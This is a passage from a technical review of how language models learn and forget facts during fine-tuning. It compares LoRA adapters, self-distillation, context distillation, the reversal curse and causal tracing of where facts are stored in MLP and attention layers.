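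Self-distillation also reduced forgetting in a test with 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training and 1.7 points with self-distillation, and the quality of the model's replies did not drop. But the test used only 229 facts, so the difference between the methods is about 13 answers.

These experiments combined self-distillation with full fine-tuning, not LoRA. The method doesn't require full fine-tuning, and a developer could use an early copy of an adapter as the teacher. On present evidence, this looks more promising than relying on low rank to protect against forgetting.

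### Damage before the new facts are learned

Interference may not account for all the forgetting, because some of it occurs before a model has learned many new facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed in the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people improved the final result but did not prevent the early drop.

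Zucchet and colleagues agree with Kaplan and colleagues that new associations corrupt old ones. They place the damage in the associations stored in the MLP layers, because the model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning and a simple network without attention layers behaved similarly. But their small model's recall of known facts collapsed before it learned the new ones, whereas in the other studies models forgot known facts mainly as they learned new ones. If recall also collapsed first in large models, early stopping would offer little protection. The small model may have been unusually vulnerable, because it had learned only biographies, all containing the same six kinds of fact.

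*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also reports early damage, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers first taught the model the birth year, death year, university and degree subject of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned all its weights on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. In some runs, they replaced all the training questions about one attribute, such as university, with questions about people the model had never seen.

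After three passes, accuracy on test questions about that attribute had fallen by more than half. It fell less on the other attributes and on real-world questions. The model needed about 20 passes to learn most of the new facts, so it probably lost much of this accuracy before it had learned them.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the mix of known and new facts within each attribute. When Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of the known questions about one attribute with new ones and kept the rest, accuracy fell only slightly. When they left out the remaining known questions, the same small number of new facts reduced accuracy severely. This fits the behavioural explanation well. If the model cannot answer any of the university questions in its training data, those examples do not reward it for recalling stored facts about universities. Known examples could also help by reinforcing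 the stored facts themselves, but the next experiment suggests that this is not their only effect.

Dang and colleagues trained the model on new facts first and known facts last, with the known facts making up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on the test people was then almost as high as after training on known facts alone. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. The known facts in the final stage were not about the test people, so the model could not have relearned the facts about them. Those facts must have stayed in its weights even when it had lost the ability to recall them. Some of what researchers call forgetting is therefore reversible, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that this may also be true of the losses they measured.

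The two studies of invented people have conflicting results about attention. Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts reduced the model's attention to the name in the question, and that errors increased as this attention fell. Penalizing changes to the output of the attention layers reduced the errors. But on real-world questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the key names fell further, so attention to names cannot be the whole explanation. Zucchet and colleagues used biographies in both stages of training, while Dang and colleagues switched from biographies to questions. This change of format may have caused the attention layers to change more.

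Dang and colleagues also studied how errors spread to other tasks. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, then tested it on versions of the same questions with different wording or a different meaning.

| Test questions | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task as in training | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
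| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

The wording of the questions mattered far more than their meaning, so the idea of overlap applies to questions as well as to the names of subjects. This may help explain why training PaLM 2-S on unfamiliar locations made it worse at naming founders, since both kinds of question are short and similar in form.

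### Popular facts and the spread of errors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which known facts are most at risk of being forgotten in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata, linking facts that share a person, place or other entity. They count a fact as popular if many facts in the network have the same answer. They used rank-20 adapters on the query and value matrices to teach models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, with 150 differently worded examples of each. They then tested facts up to five links away that the model had got right before this training.

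In all four models, correct answers about popular facts were more likely to become wrong than those about obscure facts. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors in other answers, although this pattern was clear in only one model. The share of correct answers that became wrong ranged from 21% in Gemma-4-31B to 52% in Qwen3.5-9B, so a low rank alone did not prevent these updates from affecting other answers.

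Such high rates may reflect general damage as much as errors spreading from fact to fact. In one set of tests on Qwen3.5-9B, 80% of correct answers became wrong two links away and 75% five links away, so the rate barely fell with distance. Zhang and colleagues describe a check on 50 unrelated questions that could detect general damage, but they report no scores for it.

Two of their findings seem to conflict with those of Kaplan and colleagues. The first is that similar names explained few of the errors. Across about 139,000 pairs of entities, similar spelling had a correlation of only 0.05 with an answer becoming wrong. When two names were nearly identical, 64% of answers became wrong, compared with 35% when they were very different. But fewer than 1% of pairs had nearly identical names. The findings probably don't really conflict, because spelling is a poor guide to how a model represents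 things. "Lyon" and "Marseille" have few letters in common, but a model may well represent them similarly.

The second conflict is that Zhang and colleagues define popularity by a fact's answer, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that answers made little difference and the similarity of subjects mattered most. Both could be right if facts with popular answers also tend to have similar subjects. For example, thousands of towns share the answer "United States", and the model's internal representations of those towns may be similar. Zhang and colleagues compared spelling rather than internal representations, so their results neither support nor rule out this explanation. The experiments also differ in that Zhang and colleagues replaced true facts with false ones, while Kaplan and colleagues added facts about made-up places.

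Zhang and colleagues used their finding to choose which facts to protect. They added a penalty, similar to the one in self-distillation, for changing the model's predictions on 100 known facts unrelated to the update. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average share of answers that became wrong fell from 79.8% without the penalty to 74.7% with randomly chosen facts and 68.0% with popular ones. On a different benchmark, where the model learned 100 false facts at once, protecting popular facts reduced the share from 89.7% to 41.4%. Protecting popular facts worked better than protecting random ones, but the model still forgot far more than Kaplan and colleagues saw with self-distillation, which applied its penalty to every training example.

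## Whether a stored fact can be used and not only repeated

A rank-1 adapter can return thousands of trained answers, but critics object that it may have memorised strings of words instead of facts. Only questions it was not trained on can test this. Xu and colleagues warn that results on such tests depend on both what a model has memorised and how well it understands the question, so a wrong answer does not prove that a fact is missing.

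### Three questions about one fact

Suppose a developer trains an adapter to answer "Which band is Matthew Barlow a member of?" with "Ashes of Ares". Three new questions would test the adapter in different ways.

- Rewording: "What is the name of Matthew Barlow's group?" The adapter has to respond to something the two questions share, ideally the name, and not to the exact wording of the first.
- Reversal: "Who is a member of Ashes of Ares?" The model now has to produce the name from the band. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, learning to predict B after A does not directly reinforce predicting A after B. In question-and-answer training, the name appears only in the question, so it is never a target.
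- Two-step inference: "Which country does Matthew Barlow's band come from?" The model may know from pre-training where the band comes from, but it has to recall the band early enough for later layers to look up the country. This is easier if the model can write out its reasoning, because it can name the band first and then answer an ordinary question about it.

Overlap between keys, which made ROME's edits affect other subjects, also helps to explain why an adapter might pass the first test and fail the others. *Position* (2025), a paper on combining LoRA adapters, derives the smallest update that changes a simplified transformer's answer to one prompt. This update affects another prompt only to the extent that the two prompts' hidden vectors overlap. If a reworded question gets 0.9 of the intended change, the model will probably still name the band, but if a two-step question gets only 0.3,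 the model may give the old answer.

The smallest update for one prompt has rank one, even if the developer allows a higher rank. Raising the rank therefore does not widen the range of questions that trigger the fact. Training on more prompts widens that range because the update then has to work for all of them.

### Why varied restatements help

Allen-Zhu and Li showed how much the wording of the training text matters. As in their work on capacity, they trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, this time 100,000 people with six facts each. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had already seen.

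With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. With a single biography, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to everything that came before it, as if it had learned that someone born on a certain date who studied at a certain university works at Meta. A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. With varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the person's name appeared.

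The order of the sentences mattered as well as their wording. Five differently worded biographies with their sentences in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, while five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%. A developer who only paraphrases a document sentence by sentence may therefore miss much of the benefit.

Fine-tuning afterwards could not fix the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li tried full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 2 to 32 on the query and value matrices, with further low-rank updates to the word embeddings. With full fine-tuning, the model learned the answers about the first half of the people almost perfectly, but neither method gave good results on the second half, so low rank was clearly not the obstacle. However, these adapters only had to draw out facts stored in pre-training, so the experiment does not show how well a model could recall facts added by an adapter when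 the wording changes.

Mixing the questions into pre-training worked much better, reaching 86.6% accuracy on the second half even when each person had only one biography. This suggests training an adapter on documents and questions together rather than one after the other.

### The reversal curse

Training on paraphrases of a fact does not help a model recall it in reverse if every paraphrase presents the fact in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When new questions gave the description and asked for the name, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned with the description first, and 0% of the time for facts it had learned with the name first. For the name-first facts, the correct name was no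 more probable than a random one from the training data.

The model could easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, so it did not lack the necessary logic. The same failure appeared in Llama models and, in separate work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in models trained from scratch. The failure is therefore not specific to adapters.

Later research traced the problem largely to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

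These methods may work by teaching the reversed statement as a second fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal succeeds only when training makes the original subject a prediction target. Its measurements suggest that models store the two directions as separate entries. But *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained from scratch on networks of related facts could infer reversed facts absent from their training data. A transformer can evidently learn to reverse facts, but a developer with an ordinary pre-trained model would do better to include both directions in the training data.

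### Adapters trained on research papers

The research-paper experiments by Back and colleagues test harder material. Their benchmark, PaperQA, has 450 questions, 30 on the introduction of each of the 15 papers, divided equally into three levels. Questions at the first level ask for stated facts, those at the second ask how ideas in the text relate, and those at the third ask about the overall argument, such as which research gap the paper addresses.

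GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference and graded it from 0 to 10. A 10 means the answer is complete and adds nothing irrelevant. Grades of 7 to 9 allow a minor omission, 4 to 6 mean the general idea is right but something important is wrong or missing, and 1 to 3 mean the answer is on topic but wrong. The grader did not penalise brevity, so the single word "Diffuser" earned a 10 when a question asked for the name of a planning system.

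The adapters had rank 16, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the additional training material.

| Training data | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 947 | 3.187 | 4.587 |
| 40 question-and-answer pairs | 1,401 | 5.893 | 5.409 |
| Original text and 40 pairs | 1,841 | 6.300 | 5.371 |
| 8 summaries and 40 pairs | 2,995 | 6.380 | 5.662 |
| 4 rewrites and 40 pairs | 3,004 | 6.650 | 5.427 |
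| All of the above | 4,088 | 6.822 | 5.614 |

Lack of capacity cannot explain the poor results with the original text. By the earlier estimates, a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can store about 84 million bits, and an introduction contains fewer than 1,000. Every run also lasted 1,000 steps with eight examples per step, so the larger datasets provided more varied examples, each repeated fewer times, without adding training steps.

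Some of the improvement probably came from practice with the question format, since the test also consisted of questions. But Back and colleagues also got higher scores with summaries and rewrites on their own than with the original text, and neither of those gives practice with questions. The scores in the table are averages across all three levels, so they do not show how much of the gain was in inference and how much in recall.

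Qwen3-8B improved much less than Llama, perhaps partly because of the learning rate. When Back and colleagues later searched for the best settings for each size of Qwen3, they chose a rate for this model ten times the one used for the table. In that comparison, scores rose from the model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 1.7 billion, hardly changed from 1.7 to 8 billion, and rose again at 14 billion. A developer with a mid-sized model may therefore gain more from better training data than from a somewhat larger model.

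The quality of the generated data also mattered. Adapters trained on 20 question-and-answer pairs per paper scored higher when GPT-4.1 wrote the pairs than when the 8-billion-parameter model under study wrote its own.

However, a small model can learn to write better training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B read a passage and list its implications, then trained a LoRA adapter on both. They tested the adapted model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They also trained the model to write lists more like the ones that led to the best answers.

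| Training data | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The model's implications after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The passage alone was almost useless, as it was for Llama on PaperQA. This use of rewards is consistent with the one-bit limit on reinforcement learning, because the reward only had to select good ways of restating a passage. The facts came from the passage and entered the adapter through supervised training.

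### Learning from a model that has read the document

Another approach changes the training objective. In context distillation, a teacher model has the document in its prompt, and a copy without the document learns to imitate it. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, training adjusts the adapter to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL( P(y | x, c) ‖ P_adapter(y | x) )

In Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, the teacher lacked the new facts and served only to preserve old ones. Here the teacher supplies the new facts and whatever it can infer from the document.

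In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-16 adapter for each document in this way, matching the teacher's hidden states as well as its probabilities. They tested the adapters on NarrativeQA, whose questions can require combining information from across a long story, and on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts where guessing gives 25%. They trained a second adapter on questions about other documents to teach the model the task.

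The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. NarrativeQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and QuALITY scores are percentages.

| Source of document knowledge | NarrativeQA | NarrativeQA with task adapter | QuALITY | QuALITY with task adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 20.9 | 27.8 | 39.3 |
| Adapter, next-token training on the document | 17.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 | 40.9 |
| Adapter, distillation on the document | 24.5 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 45.8 |
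| Adapter, distillation on summaries and questions | 27.3 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 59.1 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 28.2 | 36.7 | 41.0 | 62.2 |

The task adapter makes it possible to separate knowledge from format. On QuALITY, it raised the score by 11.5 points without any information about the documents. An adapter trained on the raw document added only another 1.6 points, so it held little the model could use, even after the model had learned the task. The best distilled adapter added 19.8 points. Both document adapters had the same rank, so the difference must come from how Caccia and colleagues trained them.

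The training data seem to have mattered more than the training objective. Another QuALITY test compared the two objectives on the same mixture of summaries, questions and descriptions of how people and things in the text relate. Next-token training scored 36.6% and distillation 40.0%. With a task adapter, they scored 58.4% and 60.5%.

Back and colleagues also found that distillation was not always better. With Llama-3.1-8B, their reproduction of the method scored slightly higher than their own adapters on NarrativeQA (29.1 against 27.1) but much lower on QuALITY (30.2% against 42.4%). Putting the full text in the prompt gave 70.2% on QuALITY, whereas Caccia and colleagues report only 46.0% for the same setup and model. Small details of prompting and scoring can evidently change this comparison a great deal, so the apparent advantage of Caccia and colleagues' adapters over the full text deserves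 little weight.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) used context distillation on many documents to train a separate network that reads a document and produces an adapter for it in less than a second. For short passages, the adapters had rank 8 and covered one MLP matrix per layer of a two-billion-parameter model. The researchers compared them with adapters of the same size trained by ordinary context distillation on each passage. The table gives results for 100 examples from SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. A score of 1 would mean the model with the adapter did as well as the same model with the passage in its prompt.

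| How the adapter was made | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.506 |
| Distillation on 50 generated questions | 0.601 |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.650 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, without seeing the test question | 0.866 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 |

These results are the clearest evidence that low rank was not the main limit. The Doc-to-LoRA adapters were tested on unseen questions and did much better than trained adapters of the same rank in the same layers, so usable rank-8 adapters existed but ordinary training on 100 questions did not produce them. The last row is a weaker test because that adapter only had to work for one question.

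Reasoning was harder than finding an answer in the text. In the main experiments, Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.814 on SQuAD but 0.655 on DROP, whose questions involve operations such as counting and arithmetic. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts, it scored about 0.85. This last result is encouraging, but it measures how close the adapted model came to a small model reading the same text, so it doesn't show how well either model reasoned.

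### Two-step questions and the role of rank

Direct comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning on these tests are rare. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) comes closest for two-step questions. The model struggled to learn them with LoRA, even at rank 32 on the query and value matrices and rank 128 on the embeddings. With full fine-tuning, it reached 99% accuracy on questions about one group of people but only 1% on those about a held-out group. Its accuracy on single facts about the held-out people also fell to 1%.

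Low rank may therefore have made the training questions harder to learn, but removing the rank limit did not give the model a general ability to combine facts. In nine further experiments, the model never correctly answered a two-step question about held-out people, even when it could answer each step as a separate question.

Fine-tuning itself seems to be part of the problem. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can generalise more narrowly from fine-tuning than from the same information in a prompt. When the fact about Matthew Barlow is in the prompt, attention layers can use it from either direction and at any step, but the model first has to retrieve it with a suitable key if it is stored in the weights.

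Current evidence suggests that models fail on reworded questions mainly because the training data states each fact in only one way. Failures to reverse a fact, or to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, have more to do with next-token fine-tuning and also occur in models without adapters. Low rank is the least likely of the three causes when the set of facts is small, but a proper test would compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same varied restatements, with the learning rate tuned for each.

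The most practical remedy is to put the inferences into the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* reports that this helps when a model generates the inferences from the original information in its prompt. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) takes a similar approach. It embeds each new fact in a story, generates multi-step questions that depend on the fact, and trains the model on a teacher's answers. For Matthew Barlow, the data would include a question about his band's home country. The model might learn to combine facts in general, or it might only memorise one more answer, so the test questions would have to require combinations that were not in the training data.

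## Where in the network facts and format are written

A developer who wants an adapter to learn facts, or to learn a format without any facts, has to decide which matrices the adapter should cover. The usual advice for facts is to include the MLP layers, often on the grounds that a transformer keeps its knowledge there. That explanation combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

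- Training can write new facts mainly into MLP layers.
- MLP layers hold the facts that a model learned in pre-training.
- Format and facts occupy separate weights, so training can change one without the other.

New facts could go into MLP layers even if older facts were spread across the whole network, and a layer that holds facts could also hold format.

### MLP layers as key-value stores

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave the idea its best-known form. "Feed-forward" is another name for MLP layers. Leaving out some constants, the output of such a layer is a sum over pairs of vectors:

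MLP(x) = f(k₁·x)v₁ + f(k₂·x)v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x)vₙ

Here x is the hidden state entering the layer. The keys k₁ to kₙ come from the layer's first matrix and the values v₁ to vₙ from its second. The function f turns negative numbers into zero or something close to it. The more strongly x matches a key, the more of the paired value the layer adds to the hidden state. If one key gives a match of 3 and all the others give negative numbers, the output is roughly three times that key's value. The paper's conjecture is that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text, while its value represents the tokens likely to follow.

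According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as the hidden state has dimensions. In Llama and Qwen models, the gate and up matrices together set how strongly the input matches each key, and the down matrix holds the values.

The formula describes a layer with random weights equally well, so it is not evidence that the values contain facts. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a key. ROME writes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of matches as a single key in this method, so one fact can involve thousands of the formula's key-value pairs.

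### Tracing a fact through the network

To find out which parts of a model matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its hidden states.
2. They run the prompt again after adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". This hides the subject from the model, so "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
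3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved states at a chosen position and layer. The resulting increase in the probability of "Seattle" is the effect of that state.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

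A hidden state can carry information that other layers retrieved, so a strong effect from restoring it does not by itself show which weights hold a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which they restored a state from an early layer but kept the later MLP outputs at that token as they were in the noisy run. The early state then lost most of its effect. Keeping the later attention outputs from the noisy run instead caused no such loss, so the early state seems to help mainly because later MLP layers use it to retrieve information.

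Their explanation is that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and attention layers later copy this information to the end of the prompt. If so, the model would need attention to state a fact even if the attention layers stored no facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a two-layer toy model, where the first MLP layer had the larger effect.

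### Whether a fact's location predicts where to edit it

ROME's results seemed to confirm this account. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers instead, the model tended to repeat the new answer without the broader change that MLP edits produced.

These comparisons used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) looked at facts one by one in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each with a false one, trying nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. For example, raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 50%.

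Edits did not score highest in the layers where tracing found the strongest effects, which suggests that a fact is not always easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but editing within the usual range still changed them.

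The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. This is limited evidence against causal tracing, because ROME averaged over 96% in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, such as whether an edit survived rewording, and with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. In all these tests, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

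Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the hidden state, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. The two groups differ mainly over what a successful edit proves. If edits work in almost any layer, success in a particular one is poor evidence that the original fact was stored there.

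The objection applies to the choice among MLP layers, not to the choice between MLP and attention. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights, and Hase and colleagues traced only MLP layers. They also accept that causal tracing helped to reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token. But attention had some effect there too, and Kaplan and colleagues cite several studies that found factual associations in attention weights. MLP layers probably contribute much to recalling pre-trained facts, but the evidence does not show that they store all of them, and tracing a fact to a layer does not establish that the fact is stored in that layer's weights.

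For an adapter, where training can put new facts matters more than where the model stores old ones. The exact layer may not matter much. For example, Xu and colleagues' rank-64 adapter learned thousands of phone numbers in the MLP block of a single layer.

### Training some layers and freezing the rest

Kaplan and colleagues tested directly where fine-tuning can write facts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on their usual mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, updating only some of the model's matrices. Unlike LoRA, this method didn't limit the rank of the changes. The table gives the accuracy on each set of facts after training.

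| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query only | 0.006 | 0.912 | 0.901 |
| Attention, key only | 0.006 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Attention, value only | 0.005 | 0.920 | 0.901 |
| Attention, output only | 0.006 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All attention matrices | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| MLP, gate and up | 0.242 | 0.977 | 0.883 |
| MLP, down only | 0.086 | 0.956 | 0.918 |
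| All MLP matrices | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| All weights | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All weights, no new facts in training | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The model learned about 80 of the 8,000 new facts when only attention was trained, and about 7,500 when only the MLP layers were trained, which is almost as many as when all its weights could change. The attention-only model also did nearly as well on held-out known facts as on the known facts it had trained on. One would expect this if it had learned how to answer the questions without memorising particular answers.

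This result does not show that attention layers are unable to store facts. They probably had enough capacity, since the model's attention layers have about 154 million parameters and 8,000 facts at 20 bits each need only 160,000 bits. The MLP layers have about 7.5 times as many parameters, which may have made learning faster at the learning rate that all the runs shared. Attention might have learned more at a higher rate.

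The results for parts of the MLP also call for caution, because a group of weights can learn few facts in a particular training run even when it is able to hold them. Training the down matrices alone taught the model only 8.6% of the new facts, although ROME writes individual facts into a single down matrix. Training the gate and up matrices taught it 24.2%, and training all three taught it 94.1%, far more than the other two results combined.

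Kaplan and colleagues think that training only attention layers prevents interference with old facts because it prevents most of the learning that causes it, not because those layers have any special ability to protect old facts. Across the table, accuracy on held-out known facts generally falls as the model learns more new ones, whichever weights are trained. The attention runs don't follow this pattern exactly, but the differences among them are small.

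Their comments on larger models support this interpretation. They report that for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training the whole attention block was not enough to prevent forgetting, and that they got the same protection only by training a single attention matrix. They attribute the forgetting to new facts that the attention matrices learned together. They give no scores for these runs, so it is unclear how many facts the matrices learned. But the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 1.3 billion parameters, more than the MLP layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they could plausibly have learned more. The result from the small model may therefore not hold for a larger one.

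Kaplan and colleagues also tried attention-only training in their Alpaca test. They had another model compare the trained model's replies to 200 instructions with reference answers. The preferred rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Training | Preferred rate | Final accuracy on held-out known facts | Drop from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
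| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| All weights | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

Attention-only training gave most of the improvement in replies with little loss of known facts. The gap in preferred rate may be even smaller than it looks. The researchers measured it after the fourth pass, but the attention-only model had reached 50.3% after the second. Repeated evaluations of the same base model also varied by up to two points. The difference in factual accuracy is about 15 questions out of 229. These results suggest that attention layers can learn an assistant's format, but the researchers did not test how many new facts from Alpaca each model learned.

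### Adapters of equal size

Attention and MLP layers had very different numbers of trainable weights in the freezing experiments. Tan and colleagues removed this difference by comparing adapters of nearly equal size. On their small model, a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices had 36,864 parameters and a rank-5 adapter on the MLP matrices had 38,400. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-3 attention adapter and a rank-1 MLP adapter each had a little over 400,000. As in their other capacity measurements, the adapters had to memorise random tokens.

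| Base model | Training | Bits per parameter, attention | Bits per parameter, MLP | MLP relative to attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, pretrained | 16,000 steps | 1.35 | 2.61 | 1.9 times |
| Small, pretrained | 64,000 steps | 1.75 | 2.89 | 1.7 times |
| Small, pretrained | 256,000 steps | 2.03 | 3.06 | 1.5 times |
| Small, random weights | 64,000 steps | 2.30 | About 3.0 | About 1.3 times |
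| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16,000 steps, learning rate 0.001 | 0.53 | 2.27 | 4.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16,000 steps, learning rate 0.003 | 0 | 2.29 | – |

The MLP adapters stored more in every case, even though the attention adapters had higher ranks. On the small model, this advantage shrank from 1.9 to 1.5 times as training continued, so the gap was partly due to attention adapters learning more slowly. Short fine-tuning runs may therefore exaggerate the difference in capacity.

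The model with random weights had no pre-trained facts in any layer, yet its MLP adapter still stored about 30% more new information than its attention adapter. Part of the MLP advantage must therefore come from the structure of the network rather than the location of old facts, perhaps because an MLP adapter can change the hidden state at a position directly. Pre-training seems to increase the advantage, mostly by making attention adapters less effective, but Tan and colleagues do not establish why.

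The much larger gap on Qwen2.5-0.5B is less reliable. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that other optimiser settings might narrow it. The MLP adapter did equally well at both learning rates, but the attention adapter failed at the higher one. With 1,200 sequences to memorise, it had stored 21% of the information after 4,000 steps but no measurable amount after 8,000, so slow learning alone does not explain the failure.

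Even in the weaker attention result, at 0.53 bits per parameter, the adapter held about 215,000 bits, enough for more than 10,000 facts of 20 bits each. This makes it harder to explain the 1% result in the freezing experiment as a limit on what attention can store. Learning random tokens differs from learning answers to questions, but it does show that attention weights can hold arbitrary new information.

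### Attention-only adapters that may have learned facts

If a model with an attention-only adapter reliably recalled many new facts, that would be a clear counterexample to the idea that facts need MLP layers. The study of popular facts by Zhang and colleagues looks at first like a good candidate, because it used attention-only adapters to teach models false facts. Each update also included 500 other questions, and training lasted up to eight passes.

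Zhang and colleagues counted an update as successful if the model gave the false answer a higher score than the other candidates on a list. A model can pass this test and still answer an open question differently, because an answer that is not on the list might score higher still. They say they checked each update this way, but they report no success rates, and their main results do not separate successful updates from failed ones.

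Training stopped early if the loss fell below 0.001, which would correspond to a probability of about 99.9% for each token of the trained answers. If most runs stopped for this reason, the adapters must have learned the answers very well, but the researchers do not report how often this happened. Many other answers became wrong, which shows that the adapters changed the models but not that they stored the intended facts.

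Making these updates is also easier than learning thousands of new facts. Most of the experiments changed one fact at a time, and the false answers were plausible alternatives such as Lyon, which a model may already associate with France. An adapter might only need to redirect the model towards an answer it could already retrieve. Zhang and colleagues found that the updates changed how much attention models paid to the names in related questions, which makes redirection a reasonable possibility, though they do not claim that it caused the errors.

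This makes the study a weak counterexample. Evidence from other attention-only adapters is also mixed. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, they did worse than MLP adapters of about the same size but still learned from the data. A better test would be to train attention-only and MLP-only adapters on the same Unknown facts, using the best learning rate for each, and then ask open questions with new wording. Current evidence suggests that putting facts in MLP layers is easier and more reliable, but it does not show that MLP layers are necessary.

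### Whether format and facts are separate

The MLP-only model in the freezing experiment learned both facts and format, so the experiment does not show a neat division with format in attention layers and facts in MLP layers. The model answered 99.7% of the trained known questions correctly, compared with 94.6% for the attention-only model, so it did not need attention updates to learn the short-answer format. Pletenev and colleagues trained their rank-1 adapter on MLP matrices alone, and it both stored thousands of facts and stopped the model from declining to answer.

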